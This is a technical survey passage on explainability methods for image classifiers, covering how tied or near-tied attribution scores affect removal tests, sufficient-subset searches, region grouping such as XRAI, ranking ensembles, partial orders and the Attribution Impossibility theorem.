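Researchers have since applied similar guarantees to other kinds of explanation. *Certified Circuits* (2026) looks for the components inside a network that carry out a task. It deletes random parts of the dataset instead of adding noise to an image, and leaves out components whose selection it can't certify. The resulting sets of components are stable under limited edits to the dataset.

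*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) addresses attacks that change the predicted class, which most tests of attribution maps exclude. It guarantees that if an attacker alters a limited number of features, at least a certain number of the altered features will be among the highest-scoring ones. The selected set should change here, because the new scores are meant to expose the alteration.

*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) calibrates the cutoff on a set of images, at a chosen confidence level. The method can then keep only the superpixels that contain enough pixels above the cutoff. The resulting guarantee holds on average over similar images, so it doesn't protect the selection for one photograph against small changes.

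*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers the most relevant advance for near-ties. It certifies which tokens receive the most attention in a transformer. For the top-1 case, it bounds the difference between two scores, C and D, instead of bounding each score separately. If an input change raises both scores together, their separate ranges overlap and a certificate based on those ranges fails, even though C always stays ahead. A bound on the difference can still certify the order. On a very small model, these certificates matched the results of random sampling and attacks at all six sizes of input change, so the bounds were nearly tight there. They still can't certify an order when the scores are exactly tied, because the difference starts at zero.

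## Testing tied pixels by removing them

Two regions can have equal scores because either one is enough for the model's prediction, because the prediction requires both, or because neither affects it. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, but you can find out by hiding each region separately, hiding both together, and then showing each one with everything else hidden.

### Interchangeable, jointly needed or unimportant

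Suppose a model's output is 1 if region B or region C is visible, and 0 if neither is. Hiding only one of them leaves the output at 1, because the other is still visible. Hiding both lowers it to 0. Occlusion hides one region at a time, so it gives B and C each a score of 0, the same as a patch of empty background.

In the Shapley calculation, whichever of B and C comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each scores 0.5. B and C tie in both maps, but a top-1 cut of the Shapley map shows only one of them, chosen arbitrarily. A viewer may wrongly conclude that covering that region would change the prediction.

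Suppose instead that the model needs both regions. Hiding either one lowers the output to 0, so each gets an occlusion score of 1. The Shapley values are still 0.5 each, because whichever region is added second gets the credit. The two models therefore have identical Shapley maps, even though hiding B lowers the output of only this one.

| Model | Output without B | Without C | Without both | Occlusion, each | Shapley, each | $r$ |
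|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neither matters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column compares the drop from hiding both regions with the sum of the separate drops:

$$r = d_{BC} - d_B - d_C$$

A positive $r$ means each region can at least partly substitute for the other. A negative $r$ means they depend on each other. If $r$ is zero, the regions contribute separately or not at all, and the drops show which.

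In a real image, the other six regions matter too. For example, B might replace C only while A is visible. Hiding B and C separately and then together would then suggest that they are interchangeable, but B alone would not support the prediction, so the test also needs to show each one alone.

Many real cases fall between these types. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a photograph of a seashore that a network classified as a shopping cart because of a fence. The fence and its reflection were both evidence for "shopping cart", but they weren't interchangeable. The network's confidence was over 83% with both visible and 52% with only the fence, and the reflection was not enough by itself.

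The result can also depend on whether $r$ is calculated from probabilities or raw scores. Suppose the predicted class in a two-class model leads by 6 in raw score, and B and C each contribute 3 to that lead. Hiding one lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.953, and hiding both lowers it to 0.5. On the probability scale, $r$ is about 0.41, so the regions look partly interchangeable. On the raw scores, $r$ is 0 because the contributions add up. Since the two can differ this much, $r$ is worth calculating on both scales.

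Testing pairs isn't enough for a larger group. If any one of B to F is sufficient by itself, hiding up to four of them changes nothing, so every pair looks unimportant. It is better to hide the whole group first. Five regions have only 32 combinations of hidden and visible, so one can then test them all. For larger groups, one has to test a random sample of combinations.

### Deletion and insertion curves

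The usual removal tests evaluate a whole map instead of a few chosen regions. *RISE* (2018), the paper that introduced the masking method of that name, proposed two of them. The deletion test works like this:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the first batch of pixels with black and record the model's probability for the original class.
3. Continue with the next batch until the whole image is black.
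4. Plot the probabilities and calculate the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test usually starts from a blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

Both tests need a complete ranking, so something has to decide the order of tied pixels. Take the model that needs only B or C, and add six regions that it ignores. Occlusion scores all eight regions at 0, so the entire ranking depends on the tie rule. If the area is the average output over the eight steps, the same map gets these results:

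| Order of the tied regions | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| B and C first | 0.125 | 1 |
| A to H | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| H to A | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| B and C last | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| Average over all orders | 0.625 | 0.75 |

Reading the array backwards triples the deletion score. The Shapley map ranks B and C first however the software orders ties, so its scores stay at 0.125 and 1.

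The remedy is to shuffle the order within each tied group, repeat the test, and report the average along with the lowest and highest results. The shuffle should also include near-tied pixels that a sampling test could not separate. If the ranges for two attribution methods overlap, the tie rule could decide which one looks better.

How much the order of tied pixels affects the test depends on how many are tied. The test commonly divides a 224 by 224 image into 224 steps of 224 pixels, and the order within a step doesn't matter. If 500 pixels tie at the top of the ranking, their order affects only the first two steps. If 60% of the pixels tie at zero, their order affects about 134 steps. Repeating the full test with 20 shuffles takes 4,480 model runs per image, which is fewer than RISE may need to make the map.

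### Tests that ignore the size of the scores

These curves depend only on the order of the scores. A to H would get the same curves if their scores were 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 1, with no near-ties. So a good deletion score is not evidence that the gap between C and D is meaningful.

Walker, Simon and colleagues, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, make a related objection. They point out that adding a constant to every score leaves the deletion and insertion results unchanged, although it makes unimportant pixels look more important. Their alternative, Magnitude Aligned Scoring, compares two curves at each step $k$ of the insertion test:

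$$AP_k = |MR_k - DR_k|$$

$MR_k$ is the model's output, rescaled from 0 to 1, and $DR_k$ is the share of the map's total score in the first $k$ batches. If the first 10% of pixels hold 30% of the total score, they should also restore 30% of the output. The method subtracts the penalty $AP$ from the insertion result and adds it to the deletion result, where lower is better.

For a photograph of a warplane, a noisy variant of Integrated Gradients scored higher than Guided Backpropagation on the model's output alone, 0.992 to 0.975. The new score subtracts a penalty, which was 0.183 for the Integrated Gradients variant and 0.067 for Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation therefore scored higher overall, 0.908 to 0.809.

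Walker and colleagues also checked whether each test ranked three attribution methods the same way across 5,000 images. For a ResNet-101 on ImageNet, agreement between images rose from 0.378 to 0.678 for deletion and from 0.479 to 0.634 for insertion, where 1 is perfect agreement. This doesn't prove the rankings are right, since a test that always penalised noisy-looking maps would also be consistent.

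The penalty can also lower the result for a map that correctly ties two regions. In the model that needs only B or C, the Shapley map gives each half of the total score, but the first one inserted restores the whole output. The penalty at that step is 0.5, which lowers the insertion result to 0.94. A map that gave B all the credit and C none would score a perfect 1. Magnitude Aligned Scoring does test the sizes of the scores, but its insertion version scores a map higher for arbitrarily favoring one of two interchangeable regions than for tying them.

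### Sufficient subsets

A different approach looks for sets of pixels that are enough by themselves. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, call such a set a sufficient input subset. With every pixel outside the set $S$ hidden, the model's confidence must still reach a threshold $\tau$, and no smaller part of $S$ may do the same:

$$f(x_S) \ge \tau, \qquad f(x_{S'}) < \tau \;\text{ for every } S' \subsetneq S$$

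Their search repeatedly hides the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least, until none are left. It then restores pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches $\tau$, and the restored pixels form the first set. To find a second set, it hides the first and starts again. It stops when the remaining pixels can't bring the confidence up to $\tau$.

The search separates cases that Shapley values don't distinguish. It finds two sets, {B} and {C}, if either B or C is enough, and one set, {B, C}, if both are necessary.

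Ties still affect which set comes first. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) noticed that the pixels chosen for one network, a ResNet20, clustered along the bottom border of the image. They suspected that the rule for breaking ties was the cause, so they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.000001 to the model's outputs during the search. They repeated this three times for each of 1,000 images, and the chosen pixels moved towards the centre. Without this check, a reader could have concluded that the network relied on the bottom edge.

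The main experiment measured how few pixels a classifier needs. Carter and colleagues trained three kinds of network on full CIFAR-10 images, then showed them only the 5% of each image's pixels that the backward search removed last, about 51 of 1,024.

| Network | Accuracy on full images | On the selected 5% | On a random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
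| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

On average, the networks were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the full images. Four people classified 100 images that showed only the selected pixels and got 19.2% right. They got 68.2% right when half of the pixels were visible.

On ImageNet, the result depended more on the network. An Inception v3's accuracy fell from 77.2% on full images to 73.9% with 10% of the pixels, while a ResNet50's fell from 76.1% to 45.1%. The sufficient pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza they traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they included sky.

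A sufficient subset shows that its pixels could support the prediction without the rest. Other pixels may be able to do the same, so the subset isn't necessarily what the model relied on in the full image. The high-scoring pixels that a top-k cut keeps may not be necessary for the prediction either. In Carter and colleagues' ImageNet examples, the backward search often removed the most salient pixels first, while the model stayed confident.

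### Counting the alternatives

Shitole and colleagues counted how many separate sufficient sets an image has. They divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 49 patches and looked for the smallest combinations that kept at least 90% of a VGG network's confidence. Checking every combination would take too long, so they used a beam search, which starts with several promising patches, adds one patch at a time to each and keeps only the best combinations.

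About 80% of the images had a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer, roughly a fifth of the image. Ten patches picked by Grad-CAM score were enough for only about 50% of the images.

The widest search found the following numbers of sets:

| Sets per image | No shared patches | At most one shared patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 59% |
| 2 | 15% | 16% |
| 3 | 2% | 8% |
| 4 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 0% | 2% |

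About 18% of the images therefore had at least two separate sets. The paper reports an average of 1.87 separate sets per image and says two was the most common number. Those figures can't both match the table, where 79% of images have only one set. The more cautious reading is that most images had one set and a substantial minority had several. The true number of alternatives may be higher, because a beam search can miss combinations.

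Shitole and colleagues then tested whether seeing the alternatives helps people. Their display shows up to three sufficient sets and how the confidence changes as patches are removed from each. Sixty students each used either this display, a Grad-CAM map or a map from I-GOS, another attribution method, to predict which of two partly covered images the network would classify more confidently. Out of ten questions, they averaged 8.6 correct answers with the new display, 5.3 with Grad-CAM and 5.4 with I-GOS. Guessing would give 5. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports an average of 57% correct without any explanation, so the Grad-CAM and I-GOS maps did not help on this task.

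The questions favoured the new display because it shows what happens when patches disappear, which the students had to predict. The students also took longer to read the new display. Still, the result fits the example of B and C. When a map highlights one sufficient region, viewers can't tell from it that another would be sufficient if the first were removed.

These experiments date from 2020 and mostly used convolutional networks that newer models have replaced, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

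### The problem of unnatural images

The main objection to all removal tests is that an image with missing pixels looks unlike anything in the model's training data. If the output falls after someone blacks out B, the cause may be the lost evidence or the unfamiliar black patch. The output can also stay high even though the removed pixels mattered. If they form the outline of a dog, for example, the model may still recognise the dog from the black silhouette.

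Redundancy makes this worse because the most informative tests hide many regions at once, which produces the least natural images. Showing that B to F are interchangeable requires hiding all five together, and showing that B is enough requires hiding the other seven regions.

One reply is to choose a test that stays close to the photograph. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion can start from a black one. This helps with the first few steps, but once a deletion test has hidden half of the image, the result is also far from the photograph.

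Another option, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), hides the top-ranked pixels in all the training and test images, then trains a new model on the altered training images so that it is used to the gaps. But this tests the new model instead of the one being explained. If B disappears from every image, the new model can learn to use C, even if the old one never did. It can also learn to predict the class from the shape of the gaps.

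Remove and Debias (ROAD), which Kaczmarek and colleagues used to choose a percentage for MetaCAM, is designed to make removed pixels hard to detect. It was introduced in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). ROAD fills in removed pixels by linear interpolation from their neighbours and adds a little noise, rather than painting them a fixed colour. In the paper's test, a network trained to spot replaced pixels in CIFAR-10 images made far more mistakes with ROAD than with a fixed colour. Results with and without retraining also agreed well enough for the paper to drop the retraining step. The method relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, so it works only for images, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes.

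ROAD reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) blurred attribution maps before testing them. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet in most comparisons, removing the pixels ranked highest by the blurred maps lowered the model's accuracy further, which made those maps look more faithful. The shape of the removed area evidently still affects the score. Blurring also reorders near-tied pixels, usually into larger clumps, so a better ROAD score after blurring doesn't show that the new order is more accurate.

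Duan, Li and colleagues, in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, used ROAD to rank eight attribution methods on two pairs of model and dataset, removing either the most important or the least important pixels first. No two of these four settings had a rank correlation above 0.8. The two removal orders disagreed even on the same model, which was the problem ROAD was meant to solve. Some of the disagreement between models may be real, because a method can be more faithful on one model than on another. Near-ties between the eight methods could also have lowered the correlations.

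The replacement colour also matters. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, compared black, white and two kinds of random filling on 2,000 ImageNet images. When they hid individual pixels, the rankings of attribution methods under two fillings sometimes correlated below 0.2. When they hid square patches instead, the correlation stayed above 0.85. However, both tests gave a good rank to a map of random numbers on a ResNet-50. Holes scattered over the whole image probably damage it so much that their exact position hardly matters.

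Carter and colleagues answer the objection differently, by training new networks on only the selected 5% of pixels. These networks were about as accurate as networks trained on full images. They conclude that the selected pixels carry real information about the class rather than merely triggering overconfidence in the model.

This reply is only partly convincing, because the first network chose the pixels to preserve its own prediction, so their positions could reveal that prediction. One result suggests this happened. A ResNet20 trained on pixels selected by a ResNet18 reached 94.9% accuracy, higher than the 92.5% it reached on full images. Networks trained on a random 5% of pixels, whose positions reveal nothing about the prediction, reached 50% to 54%. This is still far above the 10% expected by chance, so sparse pixels do carry some information.

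When only a few regions are tied, simple controls address much of the objection. These are hiding whole regions instead of scattered pixels, repeating the test with at least two fillings, such as a blur and ROAD's interpolation, and hiding patches of plain background with the same size and shape. If hiding B and C together lowers the output by 0.40, hiding either one alone lowers it by 0.02, and hiding two background patches lowers it by 0.03, then B and C are very probably interchangeable, provided both fillings give similar numbers. If hiding the background patches lowers the output by 0.35 instead, the test has mostly measured the damage to the image.

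## Grouping pixels and reporting ties

Sometimes neither more samples nor a removal test gives a reason to prefer C to D. One option is to score groups of pixels, because a group's average score varies less than a single pixel's score. The other is to keep scoring single pixels and report as tied those that no test can separate.

### How averaging reduces noise

Suppose sampling gives every pixel's score a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error in the average score of 100 pixels has a standard deviation of $0.10/\sqrt{100} = 0.01$.

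Errors in neighbouring pixels are rarely independent. A RISE mask, for example, hides or reveals a whole area at once, which raises or lowers all its scores together. If the errors of any two pixels in a group of $m$ have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average is

$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}}$$

With a correlation of only 0.1, averaging 100 pixels reduces the error to 0.033, about as much as averaging nine independent pixels would. Larger groups hardly help, since averaging 10,000 pixels only reduces the error to 0.032.

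The same formula shows how many samples it takes to separate two regions. For two single pixels with a gap of 0.01, and a standard deviation of 0.10 for their difference, the answer was 784. For two regions of 100 pixels with the same gap, it depends on how strongly the differences between matched pixels, one from each region, are correlated:

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the difference | Samples for 80% power |
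|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 86 |
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 396 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 784 |

Averaging can also narrow the gap, because a region mixes high and low scores. It can't remove an error that all the pixels share, such as one caused by a badly chosen baseline.

Taking absolute values before averaging prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling. If the true scores are all zero and the errors are normally distributed, the average of 100 absolute values is about 0.08 instead of 0. A noisy patch of background can therefore outscore a less noisy patch that matters slightly.

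### Patches and superpixels

Patches are squares on a fixed grid. Squares 14 pixels wide divide a 224 by 224 image into 256 patches of 196 pixels each. Patches are easy to reproduce, but a grid line may cut through a feature such as a dog's eye. Superpixels follow the colours and edges in the photograph, so they fit objects better, but they vary in size and depend on the segmentation software.

The square-root rule doesn't apply to LIME, which never averages pixel scores. Larger superpixels help LIME because they leave fewer coefficients to estimate from the same number of samples.

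When regions differ in size, the ranking depends on whether one adds up the scores or averages them. A region of 400 pixels that average 0.3 has a total of 120, while a region of 100 pixels that average 0.6 has a total of 60. The larger region therefore ranks first by total but second by average.

Averages over small regions are also noisier. If pixel scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard deviation of a region's average is 0.022 for 20 pixels and 0.002 for 2,000. If many regions have the same true average, the smallest ones will tend to rank highest and lowest by chance.

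### XRAI's region ranking

Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, rank regions by their average Integrated Gradients score. Their method works like this:

1. Segment the image six times, with settings that range from fine to coarse. Discard segments smaller than 20 pixels and widen the rest by 5 pixels so that they include the edges of objects.
2. Calculate Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and a white one. With only a black baseline, every black pixel would score exactly 0, however important it was.
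3. Start with an empty mask $M$. For each segment $s$, average the scores $A_i$ of the pixels that the mask doesn't yet contain:

$$g_s = \frac{1}{|s \setminus M|} \sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i$$

4. Add the segment with the highest average to the mask, and repeat until the mask covers the image or no segments remain.

Segments are ranked by the order in which they enter the mask, and a user can stop at any share of the image. In a photograph of two goldfinches, the top 3% showed one bird and the top 10% showed both. The published results come from a variant that averages over the segment and the mask together, though the researchers say the version above can do better.

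Any attribution map can replace Integrated Gradients in this procedure. *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography* (2022) uses it to compare several attribution methods on CT scans by measuring how well their top regions match outlines of the relevant tissue.

Kapishnikov and colleagues chose regions because they found single-pixel scores unreliable. They built functions of two pixels that equal 1 when both pixels have the value 127 and drop sharply when either one changes, so both pixels are equally important at that point. Integrated Gradients sometimes gave one of them no credit, depending on how the function behaved far from that point, but the two scores always added up to 1. In a real network, a different random initialisation could shift credit between pixels in the same way, and the total for a region containing both would stay the same.

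Signed scores also help when an image contains two classes. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" had positive and negative pixels on both animals. The total score was positive inside the box around the cat and negative inside the box around the dog.

To test the method, the researchers used a version of the insertion test that plots the model's accuracy against the compressed file size, a rough measure of how much information the image contains. The table shows the area under this curve for two networks, along with a measure of how well the maps matched the outlines of objects:

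| Map | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, Inception | Match with outlines (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, black and white baselines | 0.579 | 0.634 | 0.681 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.715 |
| XRAI | 0.728 | 0.727 | 0.786 |

Grouping improved greatly on the pixel map it started from, but XRAI was only marginally more accurate than Grad-CAM. On a similar curve based on the model's probability, Grad-CAM scored higher than XRAI on ResNet-50 (0.760 versus 0.749).

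XRAI's lead in matching the outlines of objects is harder to interpret because its segments already follow their edges. Giving the same segments random scores would show how much of the lead comes from the segmentation. The tests also don't measure whether the same regions would rank first after a small change to the photograph.

### The costs of grouping

Grouping can hide a small but important detail. If ten pixels in a patch of 196 score 1 and the rest score 0, the patch averages about 0.05. A thin fracture in a medical scan could disappear from the selected set this way.

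The choice of groups can also change the result completely. Suppose someone merges regions A to H into four equal pairs:

| Grouping | Average scores, highest first |
|---|---|
| AB, CD, EF, GH | 0.71, 0.505, 0.485, 0.15 |
| BC, AH, DE, FG | 0.515, 0.50, 0.495, 0.34 |

With the first grouping, AB clearly leads, although B contributes little to that lead. CD and EF are still nearly tied. With the second grouping, averaging A with H hides A's high score, and three pairs are nearly tied at the top. Grouping therefore doesn't guarantee fewer near-ties and can create new ones.

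XRAI uses six segmentations so that it depends less on any one of them, but the segments overlap. If two overlapping segments are nearly tied, adding one changes which pixels count towards the other's average, so a tiny difference in score early on can change the rest of the ranking. Repeating the analysis with other segmentation settings would reveal this sensitivity.

Merging B to F into one region would remove the near-tie, but that grouping is based on the scores. Someone who chooses groups this way is in effect reporting a tie and should say so.

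### Ensembles that choose the top patches

Different attribution methods often select different patches. In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, presented at the ESANN conference in April 2026, Xu, Anguita and colleagues studied when combining the methods' rankings helps. They applied ten methods to a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121, using ImageNet and three sets of medical images. They averaged each map over patches 14 pixels wide, ranked the patches and combined the ten rankings to find the top 20.

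They compared plain averaging with four voting rules: Borda count, Kemeny–Young, reciprocal rank fusion and the Schulze method. Borda count gives each patch points for its place in every ranking and adds them up. Kemeny–Young finds the order that disagrees least with all the rankings.

In theory, voting recovers a true ranking $\pi^*$ if the individual rankings $\pi$ are independent and their errors follow a particular pattern:

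$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto e^{-\gamma \, d(\pi, \pi^*)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two rankings. The further a ranking is from the true ranking, the less likely it should be. A larger $\gamma$ means less noise.

Independence seemed to matter little, since training the models on separate parts of the data made no meaningful difference compared with training them all on the same data. To satisfy the second condition, Xu and colleagues combined only the top few explanations, using the smallest number whose errors fitted the formula. The true ranking is unknown, so they measured errors against the ensemble's own ranking.

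The table gives the results for the ResNet-18 on ImageNet. A lower score means hiding the top 20 patches reduced the model's accuracy more, which suggests a better choice of patches.

| Voting rule | All ten explanations | Selected explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Schulze method | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Kemeny–Young | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Averaging all the explanations scored 0.37, which was worse than the 0.34 of the best single explanation (lower is better), but combining only selected explanations beat the best single one. The pattern was similar on a set of skin images, where the best single explanation scored 0.52 and combinations of selected explanations scored 0.48 or 0.49.

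The selected ensembles did worse than the best single explanation, however, when the researchers measured whether the ImageNet model's predictions changed instead of whether they were correct. The ensembles scored 0.37 to 0.43 and the single explanation 0.34 (lower is again better). The accuracy scores may also have improved simply because keeping only the top explanations discards the worst ones, rather than for the reason the theory gives. Comparing ensembles that keep different numbers of explanations would help separate the two effects.

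Voting handles near-ties poorly because it always returns an order, even if the rankings split evenly over two patches. Converting scores to ranks also discards the size of the gaps, so A's lead of 0.38 over B counts for one place, the same as C's lead of 0.01 over D. The study's robustness scores measure how much adding noise to the image changes the damage from hiding patches, so they don't show how many of the top 20 patches stay the same.

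### Partial orders

A partial order ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, use one to describe what equally good models have in common. They call a model acceptable if its error on the data is at most $\epsilon$. The collection of all such models is known as the Rashomon set. Feature $j$ ranks at least as high as feature $i$ only if every acceptable model $h$ agrees:

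$$i \preceq j \iff |\phi_i(h, x)| \le |\phi_j(h, x)| \;\text{ for every acceptable } h$$

Here $\phi_i(h, x)$ is the feature's attribution score for input $x$. They also leave out any feature whose score is positive in some acceptable models and negative in others.

Their first example uses five small neural networks trained on made-up data with four inputs. The first two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, play identical roles in the formula that generated the data. Four of the networks still ranked $x_2$ above $x_1$. The fifth, which had the second-lowest test error, ranked $x_1$ higher.

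Averaging the scores from the five networks gave 4.65 for $x_2$ and 3.90 for $x_1$, which suggests a difference that doesn't exist. Averaging the ranks also put $x_2$ first, with a consensus score of 0.87 out of 1. The partial order only ranks both inputs above $x_3$. It omits $x_4$, which had no effect on the data and whose sign varied between networks.

Requiring every model to agree keeps the statements consistent, whereas a majority vote can produce a cycle. If one model ranks the regions B, C, D, another C, D, B and another D, B, C, then two of the three put B above C, two put C above D and two put D above B.

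The partial order also never contradicts the average score or the average rank, as long as the averages include only acceptable models and the attribution method is linear in the model. Laberge and colleagues prove this for importance scores such as SHAP values. Their method ranks fewer pairs of features than averaging does.

The number of claims that remain depends on $\epsilon$. A strict limit may exclude good models that disagree, while a loose one lets in poor models and leaves almost nothing to report. In a study of house prices, the researchers plotted the number of remaining claims against $\epsilon$ and chose a point just after a steep drop. Even then, predictions for the cheapest house ranged from $40,000 to $83,000. The acceptable models disagreed about whether its lack of a garage raised or lowered the price, so the researchers left the garage out of the explanation.

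For additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, software can check all acceptable models by solving an optimisation problem. No such shortcut exists for an image network, so one has to retrain it several times and check the resulting sample of models. Five models are too few, because if two regions are truly tied, five independent models will still agree on their order about 6% of the time. Regions B to F form ten pairs, so if all were tied, an average of about 0.6 pairs would look ordered by chance. With ten models, that average falls to 0.02.

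The same rule works for repeated runs with different seeds or for small changes to the image. Unlike the three-way display for a top-$k$ cut, it needs no value of $k$. But adding runs can only remove statements, so one odd run may hide a real difference. A caption should give the number of runs or models that had to agree.

Two pixels can also be unranked without being equal. Suppose each score from A to H could vary independently by up to 0.012. B would always score higher than E and F, and C higher than F, but the other seven pairs among B to F could go either way. D would be unranked against both B and F, even though B always scores higher than F. Calling B to F tied is accurate only if none of their ten pairs has a settled order, as would happen if the scores could vary by up to 0.025.

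### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that ties are sometimes unavoidable. Their preprint, dated May 2026, concerns global importance, meaning a feature's average importance over many inputs. It asks for a ranking with three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher score.
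- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties.

The proof uses two features, C and D, and two models. The first model scores C higher and the second scores D higher. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, say C above D. If the ranking is stable, that order also applies to the second model. But a ranking that is faithful to the second model has to put D above C, so a complete ranking can't be both stable and faithful. The same argument works if the ranking puts D above C, except that the conflict is then with the first model.

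The theorem mostly just formalizes the point that one list can't match two models that disagree. Its practical importance depends on how often equally good models disagree. Caraker and colleagues argue that they inevitably will when two features are correlated and have interchangeable roles in the data, because nothing in training favours either one. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. This confirms the logic, but not the assumptions about how real models behave.

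Correlation alone isn't enough to predict whether two features will change places in the ranking when a model is retrained. In a dataset of tumour measurements, two features with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance changed places in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and changed places in only 2%. In a dataset of loans, the order within every correlated pair was stable.

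### Averaging over models

The proposed remedy, DASH, gives up completeness. It trains $M$ models with different seeds, averages each feature's importance over them, and treats features as tied if their averages can't be separated. The averages of features with interchangeable roles approach the same value as $M$ grows.

With a finite number of models, the averages will almost never be exactly equal. Someone who simply sorts them will get a complete ranking again. Caraker and colleagues therefore test each pair with the same kind of $z$ score as for sampling noise, except that each observation is now a whole model, and report a tie if $z$ is below 1.96. They also estimate how many models are needed for the averages to give the right order 95% of the time:

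$$M = 2.71 \, \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

If C leads D by 0.01 on average and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.03 between models, 25 models are enough. If the standard deviation is 0.10, it takes 271, which is rarely practical for an image network.

Recalculating the explanation of one model takes much less computation but doesn't solve this problem. In a simulation with strongly correlated features, a single model's explanation gave a flip rate (how often two features change places) of 18.7%. Repeatedly resampling that explanation left the rate at 18.8%, while averaging over 25 models reduced it to 3.7%. Not ranking features with overlapping confidence intervals reduced it to 3.1%, but left nearly half of the pairs unranked.

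The evidence on real data is weaker than it looks. For the tumour features with a correlation of 0.98, the flip rate was 45% with one model, 30% when averaging 25 models and 0% when averaging 50. However, all these averages came from the same 50 models. If each set was drawn without repeats, any two sets of 50 contain the same models and must agree. The formula gives about 120 as the number of models to average for this pair.

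### The neural-network experiment

Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 small neural networks on the tumour data, which has 30 features and therefore 435 pairs of features. Of these pairs, 380 (87%) changed order in more than 10% of comparisons, compared with 162 (37%) for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees.

The neural networks' scores came from KernelSHAP, which uses random samples, so the instability might have come from the sampling instead of the retraining. When a single network was explained 20 times with different samples, only 47 pairs were unstable, and increasing the sample from 50 to 200 inputs reduced this to 18. Sampling noise therefore explains only a small part of the instability.

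A more serious concern, which the paper notes, is that each seed used a different split into training and test data, so some of the variation comes from explaining different inputs. In the XGBoost experiment, keeping both sets fixed reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102. The paper doesn't report a similar control for the neural networks, so the 87% figure may overstate the effect of retraining alone.

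These networks worked on tables of measurements, not photographs. The closest test to image data used tree models to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in 64-pixel images. In that test, 572 of 2,016 pairs of pixels were unstable. The $z$ score was also a much weaker predictor of instability than on the other datasets, with a correlation of −0.42 compared with −0.81 or stronger. The researchers suggest this is because many pixels have almost no importance.

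### What the theorem means for a single photograph

Global importance, a pixel's average importance over many images, has little meaning for most photographs because the same pixel may show sky in one image and a dog's ear in the next.

The paper argues that explanations of individual inputs are, on average, at least as unstable as global ones. This assumes that averaging over inputs reduces the noise but leaves the gap between two features unchanged. But averaging can also shrink the gap. Suppose C scores 0.40 and D scores 0.10 in half the images, and the scores are swapped in the other half. Both average 0.25, so tiny changes could reverse their global order, even though every retrained model could agree on their order in each image, where the gap is 0.30.

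The short proof also applies here. If two acceptable models rank C and D differently for the same photograph, no complete ranking can be faithful to both. But the published flip rates don't show how often this happens with image networks. Finding out would require retraining the network several times, computing each copy's attribution map for the same photograph, and comparing the regions on either side of the cutoff.

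### Explaining the deployed model

The main objection to averaging over models is that only one of them made the prediction. Suppose the deployed model scores C at 0.70 and D at 0.31, while an equally good copy scores them at 0.32 and 0.69. The averages, 0.51 and 0.50, are nearly tied, although neither model treats C and D as equally important. Averaging hides how heavily the deployed model relies on C. The near-tie also doesn't indicate whether C and D are interchangeable within one model, which a removal test of that model can show.

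Caraker and colleagues accept that a fixed model can have a reproducible ranking and that their theorem applies to retraining, audits and comparisons between models. For debugging, they recommend showing the deployed model's scores alongside the average, with a warning about instability.

The paper's advice on loan decisions is less cautious. In a simulation with 25 models, the main reason given to 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants depended on which model provided the explanation. The paper recommends naming tied factors jointly, which makes the reasons consistent. But if the lender's actual model relied almost entirely on income, it would be wrong to tell the applicant that income and debt were jointly responsible, even if that explanation stayed the same across models.

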